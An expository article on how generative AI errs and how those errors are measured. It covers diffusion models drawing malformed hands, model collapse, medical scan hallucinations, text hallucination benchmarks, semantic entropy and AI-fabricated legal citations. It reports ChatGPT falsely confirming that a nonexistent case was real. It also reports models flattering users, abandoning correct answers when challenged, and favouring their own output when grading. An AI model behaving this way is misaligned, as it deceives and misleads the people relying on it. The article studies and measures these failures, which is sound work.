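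Aithal and colleagues trained models on clusters of numbers and of points on a plane. Some generated samples fell outside the clusters, mostly between neighbouring ones, and these became rarer when the clusters were further apart. The team then used simple pictures with three columns, one for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon. Each training picture had at most one of each shape, but some generated pictures had two of the same kind. The shapes were sharp, whereas averaging the pixels of two valid pictures would have made them faint, so any blending must happen in the network's internal representation.

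A model trained on photographs of normal hands likewise produced hands with extra or missing fingers. The explanation is less certain in this case, because nobody can list the clusters of hand photographs or measure the gaps between them. The best evidence for it is that a detection method based on the theory also works on hands, though less well.

At every step, the noise estimate implies a prediction of the finished picture. This prediction soon settles for a valid sample but keeps changing in the late steps for a sample in a gap. Aithal and colleagues measured how much the prediction varied over a range of steps and discarded the samples whose predictions varied most. On the toy data, this removed over 95 percent of the errors and kept 96 percent of the valid samples. On images of hands, it removed 80 percent of the errors and kept 81 percent of the good images. If 29 of every 100 hands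 were wrong, about 63 would pass the filter, including 6 wrong ones.

Later work confirmed that smoothing matters. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, made the learned score smoother on purpose, either by restricting the network's weights or by giving it less training data. Both changes put more samples in the gaps. A training method that made the score less smooth reduced errors by up to about 25 percent. They also prove a minimum for the probability that a model gives to a point at distance d from the valid data:

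probability density ≥ C × exp(−Sd − Ld²/2)

C is the model's lowest density at the edge of the valid region, S is the largest size of the score, and L is the fastest rate at which the score changes. A smooth score has a small L, which raises the guaranteed minimum. A larger L lowers that minimum, but the formula doesn't prove that this removes errors, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

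Besides smoothing, the sampling method can also cause these errors. Many products use a fast method called DDIM, which leaves out the random noise that the original method, DDPM, adds after each step. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with the exact score, a DDIM sample that is close enough to the midpoint late in the process cannot move away before sampling ends. In DDPM, the added noise can push it away. In experiments that used the same trained network with both methods, DDIM produced more errors however many steps it took. Adding a few noisy steps at the end reduced the errors.

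Ashiq and colleagues also note that with the exact score, the two methods should in theory give the same overall distribution. An exact score would therefore bring very few samples near the midpoint. Their theory explains why samples stay in the gap, but explaining why so many arrive there may still require an imperfect score.

Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, tested the variance filter on 128 generated hands and found it highly effective. An estimate of how many independent ways the model could slightly vary a picture worked better. This estimate was higher for deformed hands, as if the number of fingers were one more thing that could vary, like skin tone. Steering the late steps of generation to lower the estimate cut the share of wrong hands from 29.3 to 9.0 percent. For faces, the rate fell from 8.2 to 4.2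 percent. For animals, it fell only from 6.9 to 5.9 percent, which could be chance.

*When to Lock Attention* (2026) applies the variance measure to video, and *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) adopts the underlying definition, under which a sample is a hallucination if it has almost no probability under the distribution of real data. That definition doesn't quite match what people mean by a wrong picture, because some users want combinations that no training picture contained. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that interpolation can supply them.

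### Loss of variety

A generator can also fail by producing too few kinds of picture, which is called mode collapse. This was a well-known problem of generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. In a GAN, one network makes pictures and a second tries to distinguish them from real ones. The second network usually judges pictures one at a time, so the first can succeed by repeatedly making a few convincing kinds. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau et al., 2019) compared the objects in generated church scenes with those in the training photographs and found that people, cars and fences were often missing. An empty churchyard looks normal in any one picture, so the omission is only noticeable across many. Diffusion models are less prone to mode collapse because their training penalty covers every picture in the training set.

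Variety can also disappear over several generations of models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained successive image models on the output of earlier ones. Quality or variety declined unless each generation received enough new real pictures. When the team kept only the better-looking pictures for the next round, as people tend to do when posting generated images, quality held up but variety fell faster. Adding the same real pictures to every round only delayed the decline.

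Chance alone can cause some of this loss. If a feature occurs in one picture in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand will lack it 37 percent of the time. A model trained on that sample has no example of the feature to learn from, and neither do later models trained on its output. Errors can also accumulate over repeated rounds of training, since a six-fingered hand in the training data counts as a real hand. Aithal and colleagues found that filtering out high-variance samples before each round made repeated training more stable.

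Alemohammad and colleagues called the condition "model autophagy disorder", or MAD, after mad cow disease, which spread through feed containing the remains of infected cattle. The name fits because in both cases the harm comes from feeding a population on its own products and may not show in the first generation. It is misleading about the dose and the outlook, because mad cow disease is infectious and always fatal, while the effect of generated pictures depends on their share of the data, and fresh real pictures can prevent the decline.

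Later work on mixed data supports this less alarming view. Quentin Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2023 that repeated training stays stable if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old data with adding to it. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while adding to it keeps the error below about 1.64 times its original size. Their experiments with language and image models showed a similar contrast. The internet is closer to the case where data accumulate, since old photographs mostly stay online, but a limit on the average error does not guarantee that models can still depict rare subjects.

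### Images used as evidence

Doctors also rely on software that fills in missing parts of medical scans, where mistakes can do more harm than a wrongly drawn viaduct. Shorter scans and lower doses of radiation give the software fewer measurements, so many different pictures fit the data equally well.

Suppose a scanner measures only the total brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and the total is 10. The values could be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. To choose between them, the software needs a prior, an assumption made before any measurement about which pictures are likely. A prior that favours smooth pictures gives 5 and 5. If the true values were 9 and 1, because the first pixel was part of a small tumour, the picture no longer shows the tumour. A prior learned from scans full of bright spots might make the opposite mistake, giving 9 and 1 where the true values were 5 and 5 and so showing a tumour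 that doesn't exist. Checking the picture against the measurements reveals neither error, because the total is still 10.

Joseph Paul Cohen, Margaux Luck and Sina Honari demonstrated both mistakes in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018). They trained adversarial networks to convert one type of brain scan into another, and rewarded output that resembled a collection of target scans. The networks removed tumours when the target scans showed only healthy brains, and added tumours to healthy brains when the target scans showed only brains with tumours. The training worked as designed, because the output matched the target scans in both cases.

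*On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* (Sayantan Bhadra and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to show where a prior has introduced errors. It splits each picture into a measured part, which the measurements determine, and an invisible part, which they cannot detect. In the two-pixel example, the true values of 9 and 1 have a measured part of 5 and 5 and an invisible part of +4 and −4. The smooth reconstruction has the same measured part, but its invisible part is 0 and 0. A "hallucination map" subtracts the true invisible part from the reconstructed one, which gives −4 and +4 here, and so shows these errors separately from those caused by noise in the measurements.

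Bhadra and colleagues simulated magnetic resonance scans with missing measurements. A network trained on adult brains produced false structures when they applied it to children's brains, and the maps showed where. But computing a map requires the true picture, so researchers can use the method to test software in advance, but doctors can't use it to check a particular patient's scan.

More recently, Sobieski and colleagues used a diffusion method to reconstruct brain scans from simulated low-dose X-ray data. The method keeps the measured part unchanged, so it can invent details only in the rest. They trained a separate network to detect five types of bleeding. Its average precision, a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.38 on real scans and 0.27 on reconstructions. Their correction raised the score on reconstructions to 0.31 but hardly changed the usual measures of image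 quality.

A hospital that looked only at those quality measures would have missed the difference. But the detector was weak even on real scans and no radiologist took part, so the drop doesn't show how many diagnoses would change. The drop also combines the effects of lost detail and invented detail.

### Measuring errors in generated images

The most common measure of image generators is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares a collection of generated pictures with a collection of real ones. A network trained to recognise objects converts every picture into a list of numbers, and software computes the averages (μ) and the covariances (Σ) of those numbers for each collection:

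FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

If each picture is reduced to a single number, FID is the squared difference between the averages of the real and generated collections plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Lower is better. A collection with too little variety usually scores badly, so FID can detect mode collapse. But it can't score a single picture, and the underlying network often responds more to texture than to structure. In Sobieski and colleagues' hand experiment, the share of wrong hands fell by more than two thirds, while FID got slightly worse, from 16.3 to 16.6.

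Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*. They trained generators on images of hands with exactly five fingers, then used one program to set aside blurred or badly deformed results and another to count the fingers on the rest. FID closely tracked how many hands were blurred or deformed, but its relation to wrong counts was inconsistent. Lower FID went with fewer wrong counts for rendered household objects but more for hands. In one setting, training a model on outlines of hands along with the photographs reduced wrong counts from 16.0 to 9.7 percent. FID worsened from 23.4 to 32.1, however, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected the improvement.

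Other tests check whether a picture matches its prompt. Some use character recognition software to compare the words in the picture with those in the prompt. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) has 553 prompts for things like four clocks or a dog to the right of a tennis racket. An object detector finds the objects, and a program checks their number, colour and position. Stable Diffusion XL, a public model from 2023, got 39 percent of GenEval's counting prompts right and 15 percent of its position prompts. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) reports 85 percent for counting and 75 percent for position for the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI describes that generator as autoregressive, meaning it predicts a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text.

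Such scores depend on the software that checks the pictures. *GenEval 2* (2025) found that the original test had drifted from human judgement by up to 17.7 percentage points for newer models, because its detector was outdated for the pictures they produced. Replacing the detector with a chatbot that can read images does not necessarily help. Fu and colleagues note that even GPT-4o had trouble counting the fingers in a clear photograph.

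The leading commercial generators now rarely produce extra fingers or gibberish on signs and menus in ordinary pictures. The high error rates in recent papers come mostly from small research models or older public ones. Sobieski and colleagues' 2026 test used Stable Diffusion XL, which was then three years old, and a prompt they had searched for because it made the model fail. They found errors in 77 percent of pictures of hands, and in 53 percent after their correction. No single setting of the correction worked for every picture. Exact counts of many objects, complicated arrangements and the details of real places remain harder to get right than a single hand.

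Models also make errors when they describe pictures. In 2018 Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, a metric that compares the objects named in a caption with those people labelled in the photograph. If captions name 50 objects and 5 of them are absent, the error rate is 10 percent. A second version measures the share of captions that name at least one absent object. Rohrbach and colleagues found that models with better scores on standard caption tests sometimes named more absent objects, often ones that are common in similar scenes. For example, a caption might mention a chair because the photograph shows a table.

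CHAIR only covers 80 types of object, and a model can improve its score by writing shorter captions. POPE, which Yifan Li and colleagues published in 2023, uses yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether there is a car in the picture. Half of the correct answers are "no". In the hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear with the objects in the picture. Some early models answered "yes" almost every time and so scored about 50 percent. Current models do far better, so mistakes in the labels start to matter. When Yannic Neuhaus and Matthias Hein rechecked POPE in 2025, they found that about 9 percent of the "yes" labels were wrong.

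People can't reliably detect generated pictures either. In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid showed volunteers real faces and faces from an adversarial network. The volunteers classified 48 percent correctly, about the same as guessing, and another group that had been trained reached 59 percent. In a Microsoft quiz reported in 2025, some 12,500 people judged about 287,000 pictures and got 62 percent right. They did best on portraits and worst on landscapes, where most of them would not have known what the real place looked like.

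## Measuring false statements in text

A wrong date in text is harder to spot than an extra finger in a picture, because it looks just like a correct date. To measure errors in text, testers need questions whose answers they already know, or a document to check the output against. They then turn the results into a percentage, but several different percentages are called the "hallucination rate".

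Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right, gets 38 wrong, and abstains on 2. Model B gets 55 right, gets 9 wrong, and abstains on 36.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers ÷ all questions) | 60% | 55% |
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 38% | 9% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions attempted | 39% | 14% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 95% | 20% |
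| Right answers minus wrong answers | 22 | 46 |

Model A is more accurate than model B but does worse on every other measure. A journalist could defensibly report model B's hallucination rate as 9, 14 or 20 percent, depending on the measure. The fourth row shows that when the models fail to produce the right answer, A almost always gives a wrong one, while B usually abstains.

The fourth measure can get worse when a model gets better. Suppose B learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to abstain on. It now gets 85 right, gets 9 wrong and abstains on 6. It makes the same 9 errors, but they are now 9 of the 15 questions it doesn't get right instead of 9 of 45, so its rate rises from 20 to 60 percent. A model that abstains on every question has a rate of zero.

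### Short factual questions

In 2024, OpenAI published SimpleQA, the test on which o4-mini made many more errors than GPT-5-mini. Each question has a single short answer that should not change over time, and most are questions that an OpenAI model had answered incorrectly. OpenAI kept a question only if a second person, answering independently, gave the same answer as the person who wrote it.

Web search has made SimpleQA too easy. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 90 percent for a version of GPT-4o with search and 95.1 percent for GPT-5 with search and reasoning. About 3 percent of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so even a perfect model would score only about 97 percent.

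Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, produces a harder test that is now widely used. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. A program using GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then rewrote or discarded ambiguous ones. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court decision. The answer is Faulkner County.

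Models take the test without web search, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then compares each response with the answer key. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The key has 24.8, so the grader should count 24.8 as correct, 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect. Two of the resulting scores are:

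net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + abstentions)

The net score takes away one point for an error, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50 percent confidence.

In November 2025 only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest, 4.8, although it answered fewer questions correctly (36 percent) than GPT-5 and Grok 4 (39 percent each). GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so it answered about 49 of every 100 questions wrongly and had a net score of about −10. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a program that abstained every time would have scored zero and come fourth. Even the most cautious model attempted 42 percent of the questions.

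The current version dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on it than on the old version, but the best scores are now far above those of 2025. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, leads on both accuracy (79 percent) and net score (67), according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

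Subtracting Fable's net score from its accuracy gives the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12 percent. Fable didn't get 21 percent of the questions right, so its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, at 8 percent, but it is a very small model that can't know many of the answers and must be abstaining on most of them.

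News reports can easily obscure what such a percentage is a share of. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes Carbon as "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions". The 4.2 percent is a share of the questions that Carbon did not get right, though most readers would take it to mean 4.2 wrong answers per 100 questions. Voss also reports that Carbon got at least 45 percent right, so its wrong answers made up at most 2.3 percent of all questions.

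Either Fable or Carbon could be considered the more reliable model, depending on how much harm an error does. If Carbon got exactly 45 percent right, it would score higher than Fable once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded about 3.5 times the credit for a right one. A student revising for a quiz might prefer Fable, while a pharmacist checking a dose might prefer Carbon.

### Faithfulness to a document

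Testing summaries doesn't require a list of correct answers, because each summary can be checked against the article it summarises. Vectara, which sells software for searching and summarising documents, has ranked models this way since 2023. Each model summarises the same articles, and HHEM, a classifier Vectara trained for the purpose, estimates whether the article supports the summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM judges unsupported.

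Vectara later replaced its original articles with a larger, more difficult collection to keep up with newer models. Vectara doesn't publish this collection, which now has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's *Hallucination leaderboard*.

Voss gives July 2026 rates of 7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 3.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model. One possible reason is that a more knowledgeable model has more true but unsupported facts to add to an article.

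These rates are per summary, while other tests count individual claims, so the same model can have very different rates on the two kinds of test. If each claim in a text has a 5 percent chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a text with ten claims has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

Google's FACTS test measures faithfulness and recall separately. It has four parts, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. One part checks whether a model can answer from a supplied document without adding anything, and another checks how well it recalls facts without help. At launch, models ranked differently on these two parts.

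### Long conversations with citations

People often ask chatbots for detailed explanations and then ask follow-up questions. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test models in that situation. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. After each of the model's first two answers, another language model writes the user's follow-up question. Except in programming, the model has to cite a source for every factual claim.

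A grading program then extracts claims from the answers, searches the web for each cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is correct, but the claim is false because SimpleQA's answers are not supposed to change.

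For programming, the grader looks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and counts the whole answer as a failure if it finds one. The overall average therefore mixes a per-claim rate for three subjects with a per-answer rate for programming.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error rate of 60.0 percent without web search and 30.2 percent with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had rates of 53.8 and 38.2 percent. Both models date from late 2025, and better ones have since replaced them, so these results are more useful for judging the effect of search than current error rates. The effect of search varied by field. With it, GPT-5.2 made half as many errors in programming but slightly more in law, while Opus made slightly more in programming.

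In questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues recorded the two kinds of failure separately:

| Model | Reference wrong or nonexistent | Content not supported by the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the invented references but left many claims that the cited papers don't support. Titles are easy to find on the web, but a paper's details are often only in its PDF, which the models could not open from a search result. Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which cited research papers more often, so part of Claude's advantage may come from citing sources it could read.

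Errors became more frequent in later answers, except in programming. The models process the whole conversation each time, and between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. In programming, the follow-up questions tended to narrow the task to one function or one bug, which left fewer opportunities for error.

Reasoning reduced errors in several models, but more reasoning did not always reduce them further. In law, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46.4 percent without reasoning to 28.8 percent at the low setting, rose to 33.5 percent at medium and fell to 25.7 percent at high. For Opus, the setting made almost no difference. With more reasoning, both models included more claims and references in their answers, which gave them more chances to make errors.

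Fan and colleagues also ran a separate test with 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers. Models were more likely to decline to answer these than questions about real but little-known ones. A little familiarity may be enough for a model to attempt an answer, as with moderately well-known names in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This suggests that asking about invented things, such as Teresa Kubacka's electromagnon, has become a weak test, because a model can pass it and still make up details about real things.

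A model's hallucination rate on one type of test is a poor guide to its rate on another. On the 2025 version of AA-Omniscience, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 26 percent, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5. On HalluHard, Haiku's rate was 79.5 percent, higher than the 64.8 percent for GPT-5 with reasoning. AA-Omniscience invites models to abstain, and Haiku, which answered only 16 percent of the questions correctly, often did. HalluHard requires a detailed, referenced explanation, and its rate counts only the claims a model makes. A model with little knowledge that has to write several paragraphs will get many details wrong, even if it is good at declining short questions it can't answer.

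### Detecting errors by asking again

All these tests need a correct answer or a source. Someone asking a new question has neither, so researchers have looked for warning signs in the model's own behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues developed the best-known method, semantic entropy, to detect the inconsistent errors they call confabulations.

The method has three steps. Software first asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group in reply to a question about the capital of France. A second model trained to recognise implication, or a general language model, makes these judgements. Finally, the software computes the entropy of the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group and ln is the natural logarithm:

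entropy = −Σ p ln p

If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and the entropy is their sum, 0.90 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If they all differ, it is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. A high value means the answer may be arbitrary. The full version weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them, but simple counting works about as well and doesn't require access to them.

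Grouping answers by meaning is the important step because earlier methods measured how much the wording varied. They treated a model as highly uncertain if it phrased one correct answer in ten ways.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and arithmetic problems. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer is true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the network's internal activity.

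A score of 0.790 is useful but far from safe, since the method still puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. The score is also an average over all kinds of error, including some that the method cannot detect. If the model repeats a misconception in all ten answers, the entropy is zero, as it is for any error at temperature zero.

The method also raises false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes gave 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The full date implies the year, but not the reverse, so the software put the answers into different groups. A question with many correct answers, such as one asking for the name of a French river, would cause the same problem.

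Detecting false claims in longer texts takes extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Software split the biographies into 150 factual claims, and a model wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the software compared those answers with the original claim. This method detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

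Sampling ten answers to a question takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them takes more. In 2024 Jannik Kossen and others from the same Oxford group trained small classifiers, called semantic entropy probes, to predict the entropy from the network's internal activity during a single answer. The probes avoid most of the extra computation but are somewhat less accurate, and only people with access to the network's internals can use them.

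Li and Du (2026) try to improve the grouping in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. They point out that assigning each answer to exactly one group makes the result depend on the order of the answers and on a few doubtful judgements. Their method scores the similarity of every pair of answers and lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

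Li and Du also replace ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable "order". A higher order gives less weight to rare answers. In the example with groups of 6, 3 and 1, Rényi entropy of order 2 is −ln(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.78 instead of 0.90. They apply the formula to a matrix describing the overlapping groups, not directly to the shares, but the effect is similar. In their experiments on question answering, the new measure separated right from wrong answers better than earlier ones, especially with only a few samples. It still depends on disagreement between answers, so it also misses misconceptions that the model repeats consistently.

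### Errors in the tests

Most large tests now use language models as graders, because checking by hand is slow. Two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims from ten HalluHard answers about research papers. They agreed with each other on whether a source supported a claim 92.5 percent of the time. HalluHard's automatic grader matched their joint verdict 87.9 percent of the time. SAFE, an older program that reads only the short excerpts shown in search results, matched it 81.8 percent of the time.

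Even a grader that is right 88 percent of the time can distort measured error rates, and its mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose it mislabels 12 percent of supported claims and 12 percent of unsupported ones. If 30 of 100 claims are unsupported, it will flag about 26 of them and about 8 of the 70 supported ones, for a measured error rate of 35 percent. If only 5 are unsupported, the measured rate will be about 16 percent, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged claims will be false alarms.

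*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, Vectara's attempt to improve on its own classifier. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a model answers from documents that software has found for it.) FaithJudge gives a language model examples of hallucinations that people have labelled, then has it grade a new output. The examples made the grading substantially more accurate.

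The grading rules also affect the measured hallucination rate. In AA-Omniscience, the instructions to the original grader included a question about which version of NumPy, a software library, first supported a certain feature. The answer key gives "1.5.0", and the grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect, so that answer adds to the hallucination rate even though it would mislead hardly anyone. Under the same instructions, a response counts as an abstention if the model admits it doesn't know and then suggests two possible names.

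Errors in the answer key can greatly inflate AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. Suppose 3 percent of the key is wrong, as in SimpleQA. A model that knew every answer would then be marked wrong on 3 of every 100 questions. Those would be the only questions it missed, and it would have answered all of them instead of declining, so its hallucination rate would be 100 percent. For a model like Fable, with about 12 wrong answers per 100, such a key could account for a quarter of the apparent errors.

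Models may also have seen the questions in training, so Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and published only a tenth of the original set. A model that had trained on the published questions should do better on them than on the private ones. When the company compared 86 models in October 2026, scores on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991), and the average was 0.2 points lower on the public set. This is reassuring, but the new public questions had only just come out, so the comparison will be more informative when the company repeats it with models trained later.

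Error rates on these tests are not good estimates of everyday reliability, because testers choose hard questions and people who use chatbots ask many easier ones. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on models from many companies and used the results to make the test hard enough. OpenAI chose most of SimpleQA's questions because its models had got them wrong.

Choosing questions this way can also be unfair to the models used for the selection. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of a large set of questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the questions that the first model gets wrong, the first will score about zero on the finished test and the second about 80 percent. Using several models, as Jackson and colleagues did, reduces this bias. They acknowledge that GPT-5 may have had a different advantage, because it wrote the questions and might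 interpret its own phrasing more easily.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide evidence from real use, because a judge or an opposing lawyer can look up a cited case. The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit in New York against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing nonexistent decisions that ChatGPT had generated. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm a total of $5,000.

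Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, a court fined two attorneys more than $110,000 for briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight made-up quotations. Similar errors occur outside the courts. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia refunded part of its roughly AU$440,000 fee for a government report that contained invented academic references.

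These counts show that fabricated citations get past professionals who have a strong reason to check them. The counts are a minimum, since nobody records the fabrications that go unnoticed. The best-known database of such cases, which the legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains, includes only those in which a court has addressed the problem in a decision.

The counts cannot be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI. The count could rise eightfold in a year with no change in how often the models invent cases, if four times as many lawyers used AI and courts became twice as likely to catch a false citation. It could even rise while models improved, if lawyers responded by checking less.

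To estimate the rate of false citations in AI-assisted filings, researchers would have to draw a random sample of filings, find out which ones involved AI and check every citation. Testing the tools directly is easier. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested commercial AI research tools with legal questions. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search real legal databases before answering, gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17 and 33 percent of the questions. Fan and colleagues reused the questions for HalluHard.

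## Behavioural experiments on language models

An error rate shows how often a model answers incorrectly, but not which features of the questions caused the errors. To find out, researchers have borrowed the experimental method of psychology. They change one feature of the input, keep the rest the same, run both versions many times and compare the answers.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a chatbot praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. She submits the same poem 100 times with the sentence "I wrote this" and 100 times with "A stranger wrote this". If the chatbot calls the poem excellent 70 times in the first condition and 50 times in the second, the effect is 20 percentage points. She has to repeat the request because software draws each token at random. Even with 100 tries per condition, the 95 percent margin of error is about 13 points either way. She also needs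 to test many poems, since these results cover only one.

A benchmark, by contrast, counts a model's right answers to a fixed set of questions, so it needs an answer key. The poem experiment doesn't require anyone to decide how good the poem is, but for that reason it can't show whether the chatbot is too kind to the user or too hard on the stranger.

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz published *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, one of the first such studies. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a series of classic experiments on human judgement. In one, people read a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They then choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable than the first, but many people choose it, and so did GPT-3.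 GPT-3 often did as well as people or better on written problems like this, but small changes to the problems could make it fail badly.

Textbooks and websites discuss the Linda problem and the answer most people give, so GPT-3 may have given a human-like answer because its training text describes one. This explanation, extrapolation from text, is an alternative to any claim that a model shares a human bias. The errors on altered problems fit it well, because a model that relies on familiar text should do worse on less familiar text.

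Also in 2023, Thilo Hagendorff proposed the name "machine psychology" for a wider research programme that studies how a model's inputs affect its outputs. Unlike the circuit tracing that Lindsey and colleagues did on Claude, it doesn't examine the inside of the network. Hagendorff advised researchers to write new test items instead of copying published ones, and to try many versions of each. With Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski, he then gave a series of OpenAI models trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Over a few years, the models fell for the tricks more often as they grew larger, but then ChatGPT mostly answered correctly.

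### How long the findings last

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) checked how common such reversals are. They repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

For each finding, Queen and Zou computed a relative effect size, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it has disappeared. For example, if challenging a model's answers lowered its accuracy by 40 percentage points in the original paper and by 10 points in a new model, the new model's relative effect size is 0.25. They fitted a trend line to these values by the models' release dates and read off its value on 30 September 2026. They classified the finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained, which in this example means a drop of 8 points or less.

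| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing references, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | inventing software packages, errors in niche subjects, failing questions that take two steps, preferring longer answers when grading |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | mostly matters of preference and judgement |
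| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | praise that follows the user's preference, preferring one's own output when grading, uneven choice of "random" numbers |

Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings had disappeared or become much weaker. The verdicts describe the trend across all the models, so a finding can count as expired even if a few models still show the effect strongly.

In 2023 William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, 55 percent of the citations were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, they found that fabricated citations had become rare, though some models still produce them. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) reports that the rate is at or near zero in the leading models.

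Differences between the tests may explain why HalluHard found high rates of wrong references without web search. HalluHard tested older models, took its questions from specialised research, and also counted real papers cited incorrectly. The retest shows that the original experiment no longer works, but not that models' citations are now reliable in general.

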